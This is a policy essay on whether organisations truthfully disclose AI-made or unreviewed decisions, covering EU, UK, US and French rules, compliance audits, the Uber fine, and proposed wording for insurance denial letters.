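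The guidelines are not binding, and some of their examples are ambiguous. One accepts a public safety warning that an official approved before it went out, without describing what the official did. The official presumably had to check the substance, since cursory approval does not count under the same guidelines. But a public agency in a hurry could easily read the example as allowing officials to approve warnings without checking them.

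A publisher that relies on the exemption should make public the identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, for instance in its website's terms and conditions. Readers can then see who is responsible for the content, but not what anyone checked. The guidelines' passage on the exemption does not call for publishers to show readers any evidence of the review.

Publishers can show that they meet the conditions by signing the Code of Practice on AI-generated content, completed in June 2026. The code is voluntary, and the European Commission and the EU's AI Board have judged it adequate, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way and may receive more requests for information. National authorities handle most enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent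 of a company's worldwide turnover.

Suppose a website publishes 100 AI-written articles a day on politics and health. Checking each one for 20 minutes would take editors more than 33 hours a day. Labelling them all would take almost no time or money, though readers would trust the website slightly less. If the website expected nobody to find out, it could also leave off the labels and falsely claim that its editors had checked everything.

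An outsider would struggle to detect misuse of the exemption. Auditors could test Instagram because they knew which of their uploads were AI-generated. They have no comparable test for articles, because one that an editor checked and found correct may be identical to one that nobody opened. If an AI-written article has no label, an editor may have reviewed it or the publisher may have broken the law, and a reader may not realise that AI wrote it. No audit seems to have measured how publishers have used the exemption in its first four months.

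The label is also less informative than it could be. Readers who see "AI-generated" on a news article and assume no human was involved will now often be right, because publishers can leave the label off articles they have reviewed. But some publishers will label reviewed articles anyway, out of caution or honesty, and readers will probably mistake those articles for unreviewed text. A label that said "AI wrote this article and no editor checked it" would avoid the confusion, but the law doesn't require that wording and few publishers would choose it.

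California applied the same idea to medicine earlier. Under AB 3030, in force since January 2025, a clinic or doctor's office that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. Neither is required if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. Unlike the European guidelines, the law doesn't define what a review involves. A doctor who skims a draft and sends it could argue that this was enough, even if the draft contained an error.

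The exemption makes sense if doctors correct the drafts before sending them. A patient doesn't need a disclaimer on a message that their own doctor has checked line by line, and it might make them discount good advice. But if doctors only skim the drafts, the exemption removes the disclaimer from the messages that need it. It also removes the instructions for reaching a human, which would be useful after any kind of review. The legislature could have kept those instructions on every message and waived only the disclaimer for reviewed messages.

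Nobody seems to have published figures on how many California clinics attach the disclaimer, or on how carefully doctors read the messages that go out without it. A low number of disclaimers would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that doctors review nearly everything, that clinics rarely use AI for such messages, or that many clinics ignore the law.

### From posts to denial letters

Many problems with content labels arise because platforms don't know where a post came from. They receive files from strangers, the signals that identify AI-generated files are easy to remove, and detection software that relies on the image alone sometimes labels real photographs as AI-generated. The insurer, by contrast, chose its software, employs the reviewer, and can record whether anyone opened the file, so technical limits would be a poor excuse for labeling only a third of its unreviewed denials.

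Denial letters also shouldn't be labeled by origin, because whether AI wrote a letter doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the decision. An insurer's software might draft a letter that a doctor then checks against the patient's whole medical record, while a fixed rule from 2014 might produce a denial with no AI and no review. An AI label would appear only on the first letter, even though that decision was made more carefully. The exemptions in Article 50(4) and AB 3030 partly correct this by taking review into account, but both provisions still apply only to text that AI wrote. Neither would cover a denial that a clerk produced from a template without opening the file. Article 50(4) wouldn't cover the insurer's AI-written letters either, because the Commission does not treat private correspondence as published text.

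The experiments on readers apply less well than the audits to disclosures about unreviewed decisions. Someone scrolling through a feed has little to lose by believing a headline and can do little beyond sharing it or moving on. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI content in TikTok search results. A policyholder with a single letter to read, a bill to pay and a right to appeal has much more reason to read a label carefully, and appealing might get the decision changed. A weak effect on sharing is therefore weak evidence of how a label would affect appeals.

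A missing label is also more harmful on a denial letter than on a post, because the stakes are higher. A reader who trusts one unlabelled fake among hundreds of posts may see a correction the next day, but a policyholder who assumes an unlabelled denial was reviewed may miss the appeal deadline, and probably has no other letters to compare it with. Outsiders would also find the omission harder to spot. Researchers can collect thousands of public posts, but denial letters are private, and a researcher who sent an insurer invented claims to test its labels could be committing fraud. Testing would probably require a regulator that could inspect the insurer's files or authorise test claims.

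## Whether deployers disclose truthfully when the rules require it

An insurer that expects no inspection may find it cheaper to have staff click to confirm each decision and call that a review than to admit that nobody opened the file. Several laws already require organisations to tell people about automated decisions, and regulators and researchers have checked how organisations responded to some of them. They found some contradictory statements and many organisations that disclosed nothing, often having concluded that the law didn't apply to them.

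### What honesty costs the insurer

Suppose the insurer operates in Europe and has three options for each denial. A real review costs €12. Printing "No person reviewed your claim" costs €3, because more people complain and appeal. Having an employee click to approve the denial without reviewing it costs €0.20, but the insurer presents the click as a review, and a regulator that detects this fines the insurer €500. All four figures are invented.

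If *d* is the chance of detection, the click costs €0.20 + €500*d*. That is less than the label's €3 when *d* is below 0.56 per cent (€2.80 ÷ €500).

| Chance of detection | Click presented as review | Honest label | Real review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | €0.70 | €3 | €12 |
| 0.56% | €3.00 | €3 | €12 |
| 1% | €5.20 | €3 | €12 |
| 3% | €15.20 | €3 | €12 |

When the detection rate is above 0.56 per cent, the insurer switches to the label. It doesn't pay for real review at any detection rate, because the label avoids the fine for €9 less.

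If the law bans unreviewed denials, the insurer can't use the label and must choose between the click and a real review. The click is cheaper until the detection rate reaches 2.36 per cent. On these figures, a ban needs about four times as much detection as a labelling rule to deter the click, but a well-enforced ban gets the files read.

Making the insurer pay for its mistakes could also lead it to choose real review. At the 2 per cent error rate and 80 per cent catch rate used earlier, review prevents 1.6 wrong denials per 100 cases. The extra €9 per case is therefore worth spending if each wrong denial costs the insurer more than about €563, ignoring valid denials that the reviewer overturns by mistake.

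The €3 figure depends on how many more people appeal because of the label. If each extra appeal costs the insurer €50 and the label leads another 10 per cent of recipients to appeal, the label costs €5 a letter and the click saves money until the detection rate reaches 0.96 per cent. If the label leads only another 2 per cent to appeal, it costs €1 a letter and the threshold falls to 0.16 per cent. The more appeals the label prompts, the more reason the insurer has to lie.

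### Employers who thought a person had decided

The calculation assumes that the insurer knows its click is not a meaningful review. Many employers in Britain seem not to realise this about their own reviews. Between March 2025 and January 2026, more than 30 of them talked voluntarily to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, about how they automate recruitment. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers who automate recruitment probably make decisions about candidates with no meaningful human involvement.

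The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of these employers believed their software only supported decisions. They required hiring managers to look at candidates' scores and select people for the next stage by hand. But when many people applied, managers often seemed unlikely to look at the low scorers at all. In one case study, the software rates each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated.

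The same hiring round can therefore include real review for the successful candidates and only nominal review for the rest. An employer could say "our managers decide who goes through" and believe it, since the managers did study the people they chose. But the statement is false for the rejected candidates, who most need to know that nobody read their answers.

The number of applications helps to explain why this happens. The ICO's *Key findings* give the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 places. The company presumably bought the software to avoid having staff read every application.

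Candidates generally knew that an employer was using automated tools, because they had to play the games or answer the recorded questions. They were much less likely to learn that the tools had decided the outcome. Many employers didn't think they were making automated decisions, so they didn't fully disclose them in their privacy notices or put the required safeguards in place. Many did have a standard procedure for contesting a rejection, but a candidate who used it wouldn't know that it might lead to the first human reading of the application.

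The ICO drew these findings from conversations and documents rather than an audit, and it does not say how many employers were involved. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator may also be more careful than others. In a survey by the background-checking company Zinc, which the ICO cites, 37 per cent of 1,000 British recruitment and human resources professionals reported automating rejections entirely.

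Official statistics suggest that such decisions are much rarer. Only 1 per cent of British businesses that handle digitised personal data, and 10 per cent of large ones, reported automated decision-making in 2024, according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). The ICO infers that fully automated decisions are uncommon because many systems retain some human involvement. But the recruitment findings suggest another explanation, that organisations count a glance as involvement. The ICO also cites a survey in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, and the employer in the red, amber and green example could truthfully have said the same.

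Fines don't directly correct an honest mistake, but they give employers a reason to find out what their managers do. Under British reforms passed in 2025, employers can generally make automated decisions about candidates if they apply safeguards, so an employer that discloses such a decision truthfully is now less likely to be admitting a violation. Sixteen organisations contacted by the regulator have committed to acting on its recommendations, according to the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026).

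### New York's missing notices

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to tell candidates when they use certain automated hiring tools, and to publish a yearly audit of each tool for racial and sex bias. The notice must disclose the use of a tool, but not whether a person reviewed the decision. The duty to give notice still depends on how staff use the tool's score, so it may apply to one employer and not to another with the same software. The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

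*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that in late 2023, 155 students checked 391 employers for posted audits and notices. They searched as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

These figures don't give a rate of lawbreaking, because some of the employers may not have used such tools, and the students, who didn't apply for jobs, would have missed any notices sent after an application. The study's title refers to the more basic problem that an outsider who finds no notice can't tell whether the employer owed one. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. One employer posted a bias audit with a long disclaimer that its tool fell outside the law. Others told applicants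 that they didn't rely solely on automated tools. That doesn't exempt an employer from the law, but the statement might well reassure an applicant.

In a larger search, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 bias audits published by early November 2024, but they covered only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500. More than 98 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, although not all such software scores people.

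Employers also seem to have published mainly favourable results. The audits that the first study examined contained 386 ratios, each comparing how often a tool favoured one group with how often it favoured the group it favoured most. Only nine were below 0.8, the level below which American regulators start to suspect discrimination. Yet people who conduct such audits told interviewers that many tools on the market fall below that level, and several described clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. *Auditing Work* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime.

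Employers may have been prudent to stay silent, because the maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case built on a published audit could cost much more. The invented €3 figure leaves out this kind of cost. An insurer that prints "No person reviewed your claim" on 10,000 letters also gives each recipient evidence for a lawsuit.

Weak enforcement further reduced the risk of staying silent. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the state comptroller's December 2025 audit of the city department in charge. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached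 the department.

A regulator that recognised only one in every 17 false claims it examined would have to examine about 9.5 per cent of all cases to detect 0.56 per cent of the false claims. The city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

The law changed some conduct. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, though it still uses them elsewhere. But an employer can also avoid the law by telling its managers to give the score slightly less weight, and no outsider could tell whether the managers did so.

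### When admitting automation is lawful

Online platforms in the European Union risk less by disclosing automation truthfully. The Digital Services Act lets them remove a post automatically if they disclose the automation in the statement of reasons they send the user. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls this statement the most developed existing example of a record with prescribed content for every decision. Platforms report automation in a huge number of the entries they file in the EU's public database. So when the law permits automated decisions and requires competitors to disclose them too, deployers will disclose the absence of a human on a large scale.

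Many of the database's entries conflict with the same platforms' transparency reports. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) compares all 353 million entries that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days with the platforms' periodic reports. Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their database entries as fully automated. X marked no entries as involving automation, although its report described some. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) lists the same contradictions.

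The European Commission then standardised the reports, starting with those for the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared them with 630 million database entries and found problems with the data from all eight platforms. Pinterest, YouTube and LinkedIn declared far more automation in their reports than in the database.

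In each of these examples, the platform reported more automation in its totals than in its records of individual decisions. If the statement a user receives matches the database entry, the user has to decide whether to appeal based on the less accurate version.

The contradictions are not necessarily lies, since the 2026 study found that some platforms prepare the two kinds of record by different procedures. *Automated Transparency* (2024) explains that the duty covers automation both in finding a post and in deciding what to do about it, and staff could easily confuse the two. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) summarises earlier research in which platforms formally complied but left out many optional details that would have made the database useful. Still, a company that can sort hundreds of millions of posts by machine should be able to record whether a person saw them.

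Researchers could find these contradictions because platforms have to report on the same practices twice. If an insurer only had to label its letters, researchers would have no second report to check the labels against. Even two matching reports would be weak evidence of substantive review, since a platform could describe the same one-second glance as human moderation in both.

### Uber's €825 million fine

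In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over decisions it made about drivers between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts if it detected suspected fraud, for instance when a driver seemed to have taken a detour to raise the fare. Low customer ratings could lead to temporary or permanent deactivation. The French regulator, which worked on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions (CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026)). According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch authority also found that Uber hadn't sufficiently informed drivers that it made decisions automatically, and that Uber has since stopped both violations.

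Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Its spokesperson called the fine disproportionate and said that its policies include human review and ways for drivers to dispute a suspension (Sterling, Reuters, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also said that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

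Uber and the regulator disagree about whether any person took part in a permanent deactivation. A driver whose app stopped working had no way to know. Two national regulators became involved after a human rights organisation filed a complaint for 171 French drivers, and Uber still disputes the resulting answer.

A truthful notice would have been more awkward for Uber than for a platform removing posts, because the GDPR prohibits solely automated decisions with serious effects unless an exception applies. On the regulator's account of the facts, Uber would have admitted a violation by accurately saying "we deactivated your account without human review." A company in that position has little reason to send such a message, even though the law requires it to inform people. A ban and a duty to disclose can both be justified, but regulators shouldn't expect the disclosures to reveal much about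 violations of the ban.

The fine is large enough that it could deter a company from staying silent even if detection were very unlikely. The authority based it on Uber's 2025 turnover, not on the number of drivers, and it comes to about 1.85 per cent of that turnover, according to the trade publication PPC Land. But the drivers complained in 2020, and there is still no final judgment. PPC Land also reports an analysis in which close to 40 per cent of all GDPR fines by value had been annulled or were under challenge. It cites European statistics in which the Netherlands imposed fines in 0.03 per cent of cases from 2018 to 2023.

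The regulator found that no person was involved at all, which is easier to prove than that a person was involved but didn't think. If Uber had paid someone to approve each deactivation in four seconds, the practice might still have been illegal under the European guidance on token gestures, but the regulator would have had to show what the employee did in those four seconds. A cynical company could conclude from the case that it should have an employee click to approve each decision without reviewing it.

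In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to turn the ban on fully automating certain decisions into a list of conditions under which companies may do so. The change would make it less risky for companies to disclose that no person reviewed a decision, but some people would lose the right to have a person decide.

### Notices from public authorities

Governments make many automated decisions themselves, and a tax office has less reason than an insurer to fear losing customers. When a French authority bases an individual decision on an algorithm, it must state this explicitly in the decision, and the person affected can ask how the algorithm worked. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision without this statement has been void. This sanction is unusually strong because the person affected can invoke it without waiting for a regulator to impose a fine.

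It applies, however, only to decisions that software makes alone. If an official approves the result, the authority must still include the mention, but omitting it does not automatically void the decision. An official could therefore keep a decision from being automatically void just by clicking to approve it. In a 2024 report on algorithms in public services, the Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsman, questioned whether the human involvement in some partly automated decisions is real. Nobody seems to have counted how many French decision letters carry the mention, or how many should.

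In 2019 Finland's parliamentary ombudsman criticised the tax administration for making automated decisions without a proper legal basis. Since May 2023 the law has allowed authorities to automate decisions that need no case-by-case judgement, or for which an official has already made that judgement. Authorities must disclose in the decision that they made it automatically, and must generally give people a free way to ask for a correction.

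Finnish authorities can therefore disclose automation without admitting a violation, and they have simple wording for doing so. That should produce more truthful notices than a rule under which a truthful notice could lead to a penalty, but no published audit seems to compare the notices with what officials did. The law also leaves it to each authority to judge whether a case needs individual consideration, so an authority that judged badly could send a truthful notice about a decision it should not have automated.

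Australia's duty to list automated decisions in privacy policies starts on 10 December 2026, so nobody can yet know how organisations will comply. It covers decisions that could significantly affect people. If an employee clicks to approve a decision without reviewing it, the decision must still be listed, though it might not be under a rule that covered only full automation. But the click may move the decision from the list of those that software makes alone to the list of those it contributes to. Readers will probably assume that a person did the rest. The regulator can check in minutes whether a policy contains the lists, but needs access to the organisation's records to check that each decision is on the right one.

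### Whether admitting it makes conduct worse

Even truthful disclosure might do harm if it makes people feel free to behave worse, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. The best-known evidence on disclosure comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), in which students guessed the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who could examine the jars closely, advised them. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high.

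Advisers who gained from high guesses recommended guesses of about $20 on average if they didn't disclose that interest and about $24 if they did. Students who were told of the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough, so their guesses were less accurate than those of students who weren't told. Advisers who disclosed also earned more than those who didn't.

Advisers may have given higher recommendations because they felt it was acceptable to mislead a listener who had been warned, or because they expected listeners to discount their advice and exaggerated to compensate. An insurer's managers might similarly tolerate more wrong denials once every letter admits that no person reviewed the claim, since policyholders have been warned. They might also deny more claims to recover the money lost to extra appeals.

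Later experiments found that the result depends on what else the adviser can do. Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure helped investors when they could also sanction their advisers. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid one, so that they would have nothing to disclose. Sah (2019) found that disclosure could make advice less biased where professional norms put the client first, as in medicine, by reminding advisers of those norms. The effect of moral licensing in general also seems modest. A 2015 meta-analysis by Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, which suggests that published estimates are too high.

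None of these experiments involved a company, software or a decision that the recipient could appeal. An insurer's managers set denial rules for thousands of people they never meet, and may not feel the guilt or relief that a student feels when advising another student. A regulator could check for licensing by auditing a sample of denials before and after the insurer introduces the label. If the error rate rose from 2 to 3 per cent, an extra 100 people in every 10,000 would receive a wrong denial, more than the 12 additional corrections that the label produced in the earlier example.

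The experiment in which advisers avoided conflicts of interest most encourages supporters of the label, because an insurer that dislikes printing "No person reviewed your claim" could have somebody review the claim. The employer that stopped using automated tools for its New York jobs reacted in much the same way. But the students in the experiment could avoid having a conflict to disclose only by giving it up. Unless somebody checks, the insurer can leave the sentence off the letter whether it pays €12 for a review or €0.20 for a click.

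## How to tell real review from a signature, and what a label should say

Inspectors need a way to tell a real review from a click so they can catch insurers who pass off one as the other. Honest insurers need it too, to decide what their labels should say. Britain, California and Colorado each have a legal test, but the tests serve different purposes. In Britain and California, enough human involvement exempts a decision from the rules on automated decisions. In Colorado, the rules may still apply after a thorough human review, because they depend on whether the software influenced the outcome.

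### The legal tests

Britain's test is the shortest. Under provisions in force since 5 February 2026, a decision with legal or similarly serious effects is solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The organisation must then give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Employers have to look to guidance for what "meaningful" requires. The ICO published its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), for consultation on 31 March, and it will inform a statutory code of practice. Employers can also look at the ICO's recruitment cases, such as the red, amber and green tool described earlier, where a manager's glance at the low scorers did not count as meaningful involvement.

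California's privacy rules are more specific. According to Zweifel-Keegan, for a decision to count as having human involvement, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the software's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If the reviewer fails any of these requirements, the software has "substantially replaced" human decision-making, and the rules apply if the business is large enough or handles enough personal data.

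Colorado's law has no size threshold. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software whose output is more than a trivial factor in an important decision and affects the outcome, and it expressly includes decisions on insurance claims. The attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes their central provision, under which a score, ranking or recommendation is presumed to have influenced the decision if the deployer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". The deployer can rebut this presumption with evidence about the person who decided, such as how much time they had and what else they looked at.

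The attorney general had consulted on two versions in August, which differed mainly in how hard the presumption would be to rebut, according to the privacy law blog Byte Back (2026). In the stricter version, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the presumption arose only if the decision was consistent with the software's output. Under the adopted wording, which Staney quotes, it depends on whether the deployer saw the output. This partly addresses the business groups' complaint that the state would penalise reviewers for agreeing with accurate software. But a decision that went against the output still counts as evidence for the deployer, and a company whose software is rarely wrong will have fewer such decisions to offer.

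Colorado has a separate test for the human review that people can request after an adverse decision. The table compares it with the other American tests. British law has no similar list.

| | California: human involvement | Colorado: evidence against the presumption | Colorado: review on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Not mentioned | "The time reasonably necessary" | Not mentioned in the statute |
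| Information | The output and any other relevant information | Substantial information other than the output | Relevant, available primary evidence, plus the tool's purpose, limits, inputs and main factors |
| Competence | Can interpret and use the output | Expertise in the subject | Training in this kind of review |
| Authority | To make or change the decision | To conduct their own review | To approve, modify or override |
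| Independence | Decides on their own analysis | Reviews or analyses the case independently | Does not default to the output, and AI may not assist |

Colorado's rebuttal evidence comes closest to the definition of substantive review used here, because it is the only one that mentions time. The review on request has stricter conditions in other respects but happens after the decision.

For now, Colorado can't enforce any of this. xAI is challenging the state's AI law in federal court, and the US Justice Department has joined the case. In April, xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general asked for a pause, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars the attorney general from even investigating violations that occur up to 14 days after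 the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The order also covers any replacement law passed in that legislative session. If the court ruled on 1 March 2027, the state could never act against an employer for a violation before 16 March.

xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to make its request. Counting from 19 November gives 17 December 2026, but Staney noted in early December that the rules were not yet final, so the deadline may be later. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies get 60 days to correct a violation. During the rulemaking his department also said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations", which Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, criticised as too vague for businesses to plan around. It may be some time before anyone learns how much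 evidence is enough.

### Forty seconds per candidate

Suppose 300 people apply for a job. Software ranks them, and a recruiter goes down the ranked list, spends 40 seconds on each candidate and invites the top 20 to an interview. This takes three hours and 20 minutes.

A lot depends on what the recruiter opens in those 40 seconds. If the job requires a nursing licence, the recruiter has time to open a CV, see that it lists no licence and reject the candidate for a good reason. But nobody could weigh an unusual career or read a letter explaining a five-year gap that quickly.

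In Britain, the 280 rejections would probably count as solely automated if the recruiter saw only the ranking and a short summary. If the recruiter opened every CV, the employer could argue that this involvement was meaningful, but the argument would look weak when the 20 invitations exactly matched the software's top 20.

Under California's test, the main doubt is whether the recruiter analysed any other relevant information, since they have the necessary authority and presumably understand the ranking. Checking for a licence might be enough if that settles the matter, but skimming a CV to confirm a rank probably isn't. Even if the review fails the test, the employer may not have to offer an opt-out or a human appeal. Zweifel-Keegan reports an exception to that duty for tools that only assess a candidate's ability to do the job and do so without unlawful discrimination. A rejected candidate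 might therefore have received a description of the recruiter's role in advance and still have no right to a second review.

In Colorado the presumption applies because the recruiter saw the ranking. The rules include a hiring example in which a manager also reviews work samples and interviews every candidate. That manager still faces the presumption but can probably rebut it with evidence of the review, while a manager who just hires the top name on the list can't. The recruiter with 40 seconds is much more like the second manager. The employer would have to show that the review reasonably needed no more than 40 seconds, which it might be able to do for the missing licences.

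If the employer fails, each rejected candidate gets an explanation of the software's role within 30 days and can ask for a human review, which the employer must finish within 45 days. At 20 minutes per review, the work would take less than five hours if 5 per cent of the 280 asked, and 93 hours if all of them did. The law requires these reviews only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so an employer with many requests could argue for refusing some.

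None of these duties requires the employer to tell a candidate the most useful fact, that a recruiter looked at the application for 40 seconds with a ranking beside it. A label has to describe what happened, even though a deployer can satisfy the law by categorizing the decision correctly.

### Records that would prove a review

A deployer can only describe what happened if it kept a record. Colorado requires deployers to keep compliance records for three years, but the statute's examples, such as version numbers and changelogs, are about the software, while the evidence that rebuts the presumption is about the human reviewer. Staney, who has worked in recruiting for 20 years, can't remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they decided on a candidate. Companies only tracked how fast recruiters decided. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed with Colorado in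 October 2026, proposes recording what reviewers considered, and argues that people need to know the grounds of a decision before they can usefully object.

Every such record can be faked, though some take more effort than others:

| Record | What it can show | How someone could fake it | A possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time the file was open | Whether the reviewer could have read it | Leave the file open over lunch | Add up each reviewer's minutes for the day |
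| Documents opened | What evidence the reviewer could have seen | Open and close everything | Ask which page supports the decision |
| Verdict entered before the software's appears | What the reviewer thought unaided | Look up the ranking on another screen | See how often the reviewer repeats the software's mistakes |
| Written reasons | Whether the reviewer dealt with this case | Paste a template, or have AI write them | Search for repeated text and question the reviewer |
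| Disagreements with the software | That the reviewer does change outcomes | Overturn a few cases at random | Have someone else decide those cases again |

Logged time is more useful for disproving a review than for proving one. Four seconds is too short for a real review, but a file may stay open for ten minutes while the employee is away from the desk. Daily totals help a little, since someone who logs 200 files at five minutes each has claimed almost 17 hours of work.

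Counting disagreements as evidence of real review gives employers an incentive to stage them. A company could interview one low-ranked candidate a month, with no intention of hiring any of them, and keep the records to show the attorney general. Its override rate might then match that of a company with careful reviewers, as in the earlier comparison of three reviewers.

A verdict recorded before the software's answer appears is harder to fake with little effort, because the reviewer has to form some view of the file. Ogletree Deakins explained that under the stricter August draft, an employer could have rebutted the presumption with such a record. People may abandon a correct first verdict once they see the software's answer, as some did in the Spanish experiment, so a deployer should keep both the first and final verdicts.

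These records describe a reviewer's effort. To measure how well the reviewer catches errors, an insurer can use the planted denials suggested earlier. Before any letters go out, it would withdraw the planted denials that the reviewer approved. Fifty would be enough to separate a careful reviewer from someone who just clicks "approve". A reviewer who caught 40 of the 50 would probably have a true catch rate between 67 and 89 per cent, and one who caught seven would probably have a rate between 7 and 26 per cent. The test would not reliably rank two decent reviewers. Managers could also cheat by warning staff or by planting absurd errors, such as a denied claim for childbirth. An outsider should therefore choose the cases, ideally from real mistakes that came to light on appeal.

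Logging also puts reviewers under surveillance. An employer that used the logs to set speed targets would defeat their purpose, so a regulator might reasonably forbid that use.

### Why "reviewed: yes or no" fails

A pilot in Utah shows how much a yes-or-no label can leave out about human review. In October 2026, software from Nolla Health began prescribing acne treatments from a short list of topical drugs without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

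If Nolla told patients that a doctor had reviewed their prescription, that would be true for patient 50 as long as the approval was more than a click. For patient 300, it would be false on the day the prescription arrived and true some time later. For patient 800, it would probably never be true. "No doctor reviewed this" would be accurate for both 300 and 800 at first, but it would hide an important difference, because a doctor will look at patient 300's case and can tell them to stop using the cream. "Physicians oversee our prescribing" would be true for all three, but they would learn almost nothing from it.

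The right wording also changes at patient 101 and again at patient 501. A company that never updated its consent screen after launch would soon be misinforming nearly every patient.

A review that comes after a decision helps more when the decision is easy to reverse. Someone can stop applying a cream, and an insurer can pay a claim it had denied, but a job candidate gains little from a review that finishes after the company has filled the job. A label should therefore say when the reviewer looked, or will look, as well as what they looked at.

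### Wording for four situations

The insurer could use these sentences:

| What happened | What the letter could say |
|---|---|
| No review | "Our software denied this claim. No person looked at it." |
| Approval without examination | "Our software denied this claim. An employee approved the denial without opening your medical records." |
| Sampled checks | "Our software denied this claim. No person looked at it before we sent this letter. We check about 1 in 100 denials afterwards and will write to you if we find a mistake in yours." |
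| Full review | "Our software recommended denying this claim. A cardiologist then read your medical records and agreed. She found no record of an earlier treatment." |

Nobody has tested these sentences on policyholders, and an insurer should do so before printing thousands of them. They avoid the word "reviewed" because readers could take it to mean anything from a glance to an afternoon's work. The sentence about sampling starts with the bad news because 99 in 100 recipients will never benefit from the check and might otherwise be reassured by it. The sentence about full review mentions the software's recommendation because the cardiologist saw it first and it may have influenced her.

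All four letters should end with a list of whatever the software or the doctor failed to find, and a box to tick to request a human review. A person who has proof of an earlier treatment would then know to send it. California's SB 947, by contrast, provides only for a notice that a reviewer corroborated the output.

Describing the facts also works for cases that fall between the categories. If a nurse read a summary written by the software but not the records, the insurer can say so in the letter. A form with four boxes would push the insurer to tick the more flattering of the two closest boxes.

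The insurer will most dislike the sentence about approval without examination, because it makes the employee's job sound pointless. The insurer could avoid printing that sentence by giving the employee time to open the files, or by ending the approvals and printing the sentence about no review instead.

### Who should see what

The policyholder needs to know what happened in their own case and how to challenge the decision. They don't need the reviewer's log. A four-second review time is easy to understand, but few people could say whether 90 seconds is long enough to assess a claim for a blood test. A reviewer who knew the figure would appear in the letter might also keep the case open longer just to raise it.

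The regulator should get the logs, the results of the planted errors, and the power to compare letters with the log. This comparison doesn't require a large staff. If 5 per cent of the letters that mention a cardiologist were false, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one false letter. If only 1 per cent were false, the chance would still be 63 per cent. But the method only works if the log is accurate, so the regulator would sometimes have to interview the cardiologist.

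If the log is missing, the insurer should have to use the sentence about no review. The insurer, rather than the policyholder, would then bear the consequences of poor record-keeping. Colorado's August draft contained a similar idea. A deployer that could not explain how its software had influenced a decision would have failed its duty to inform the person, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*.

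The public needs totals, such as how many denials fell into each of the four groups last year and what share of each group an independent audit found to be wrong. Journalists and employers choosing a health plan could use those figures. The totals and the letters should come from the same log, because online platforms that prepared public reports and individual records separately ended up contradicting themselves.

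### Code and emails from AI agents

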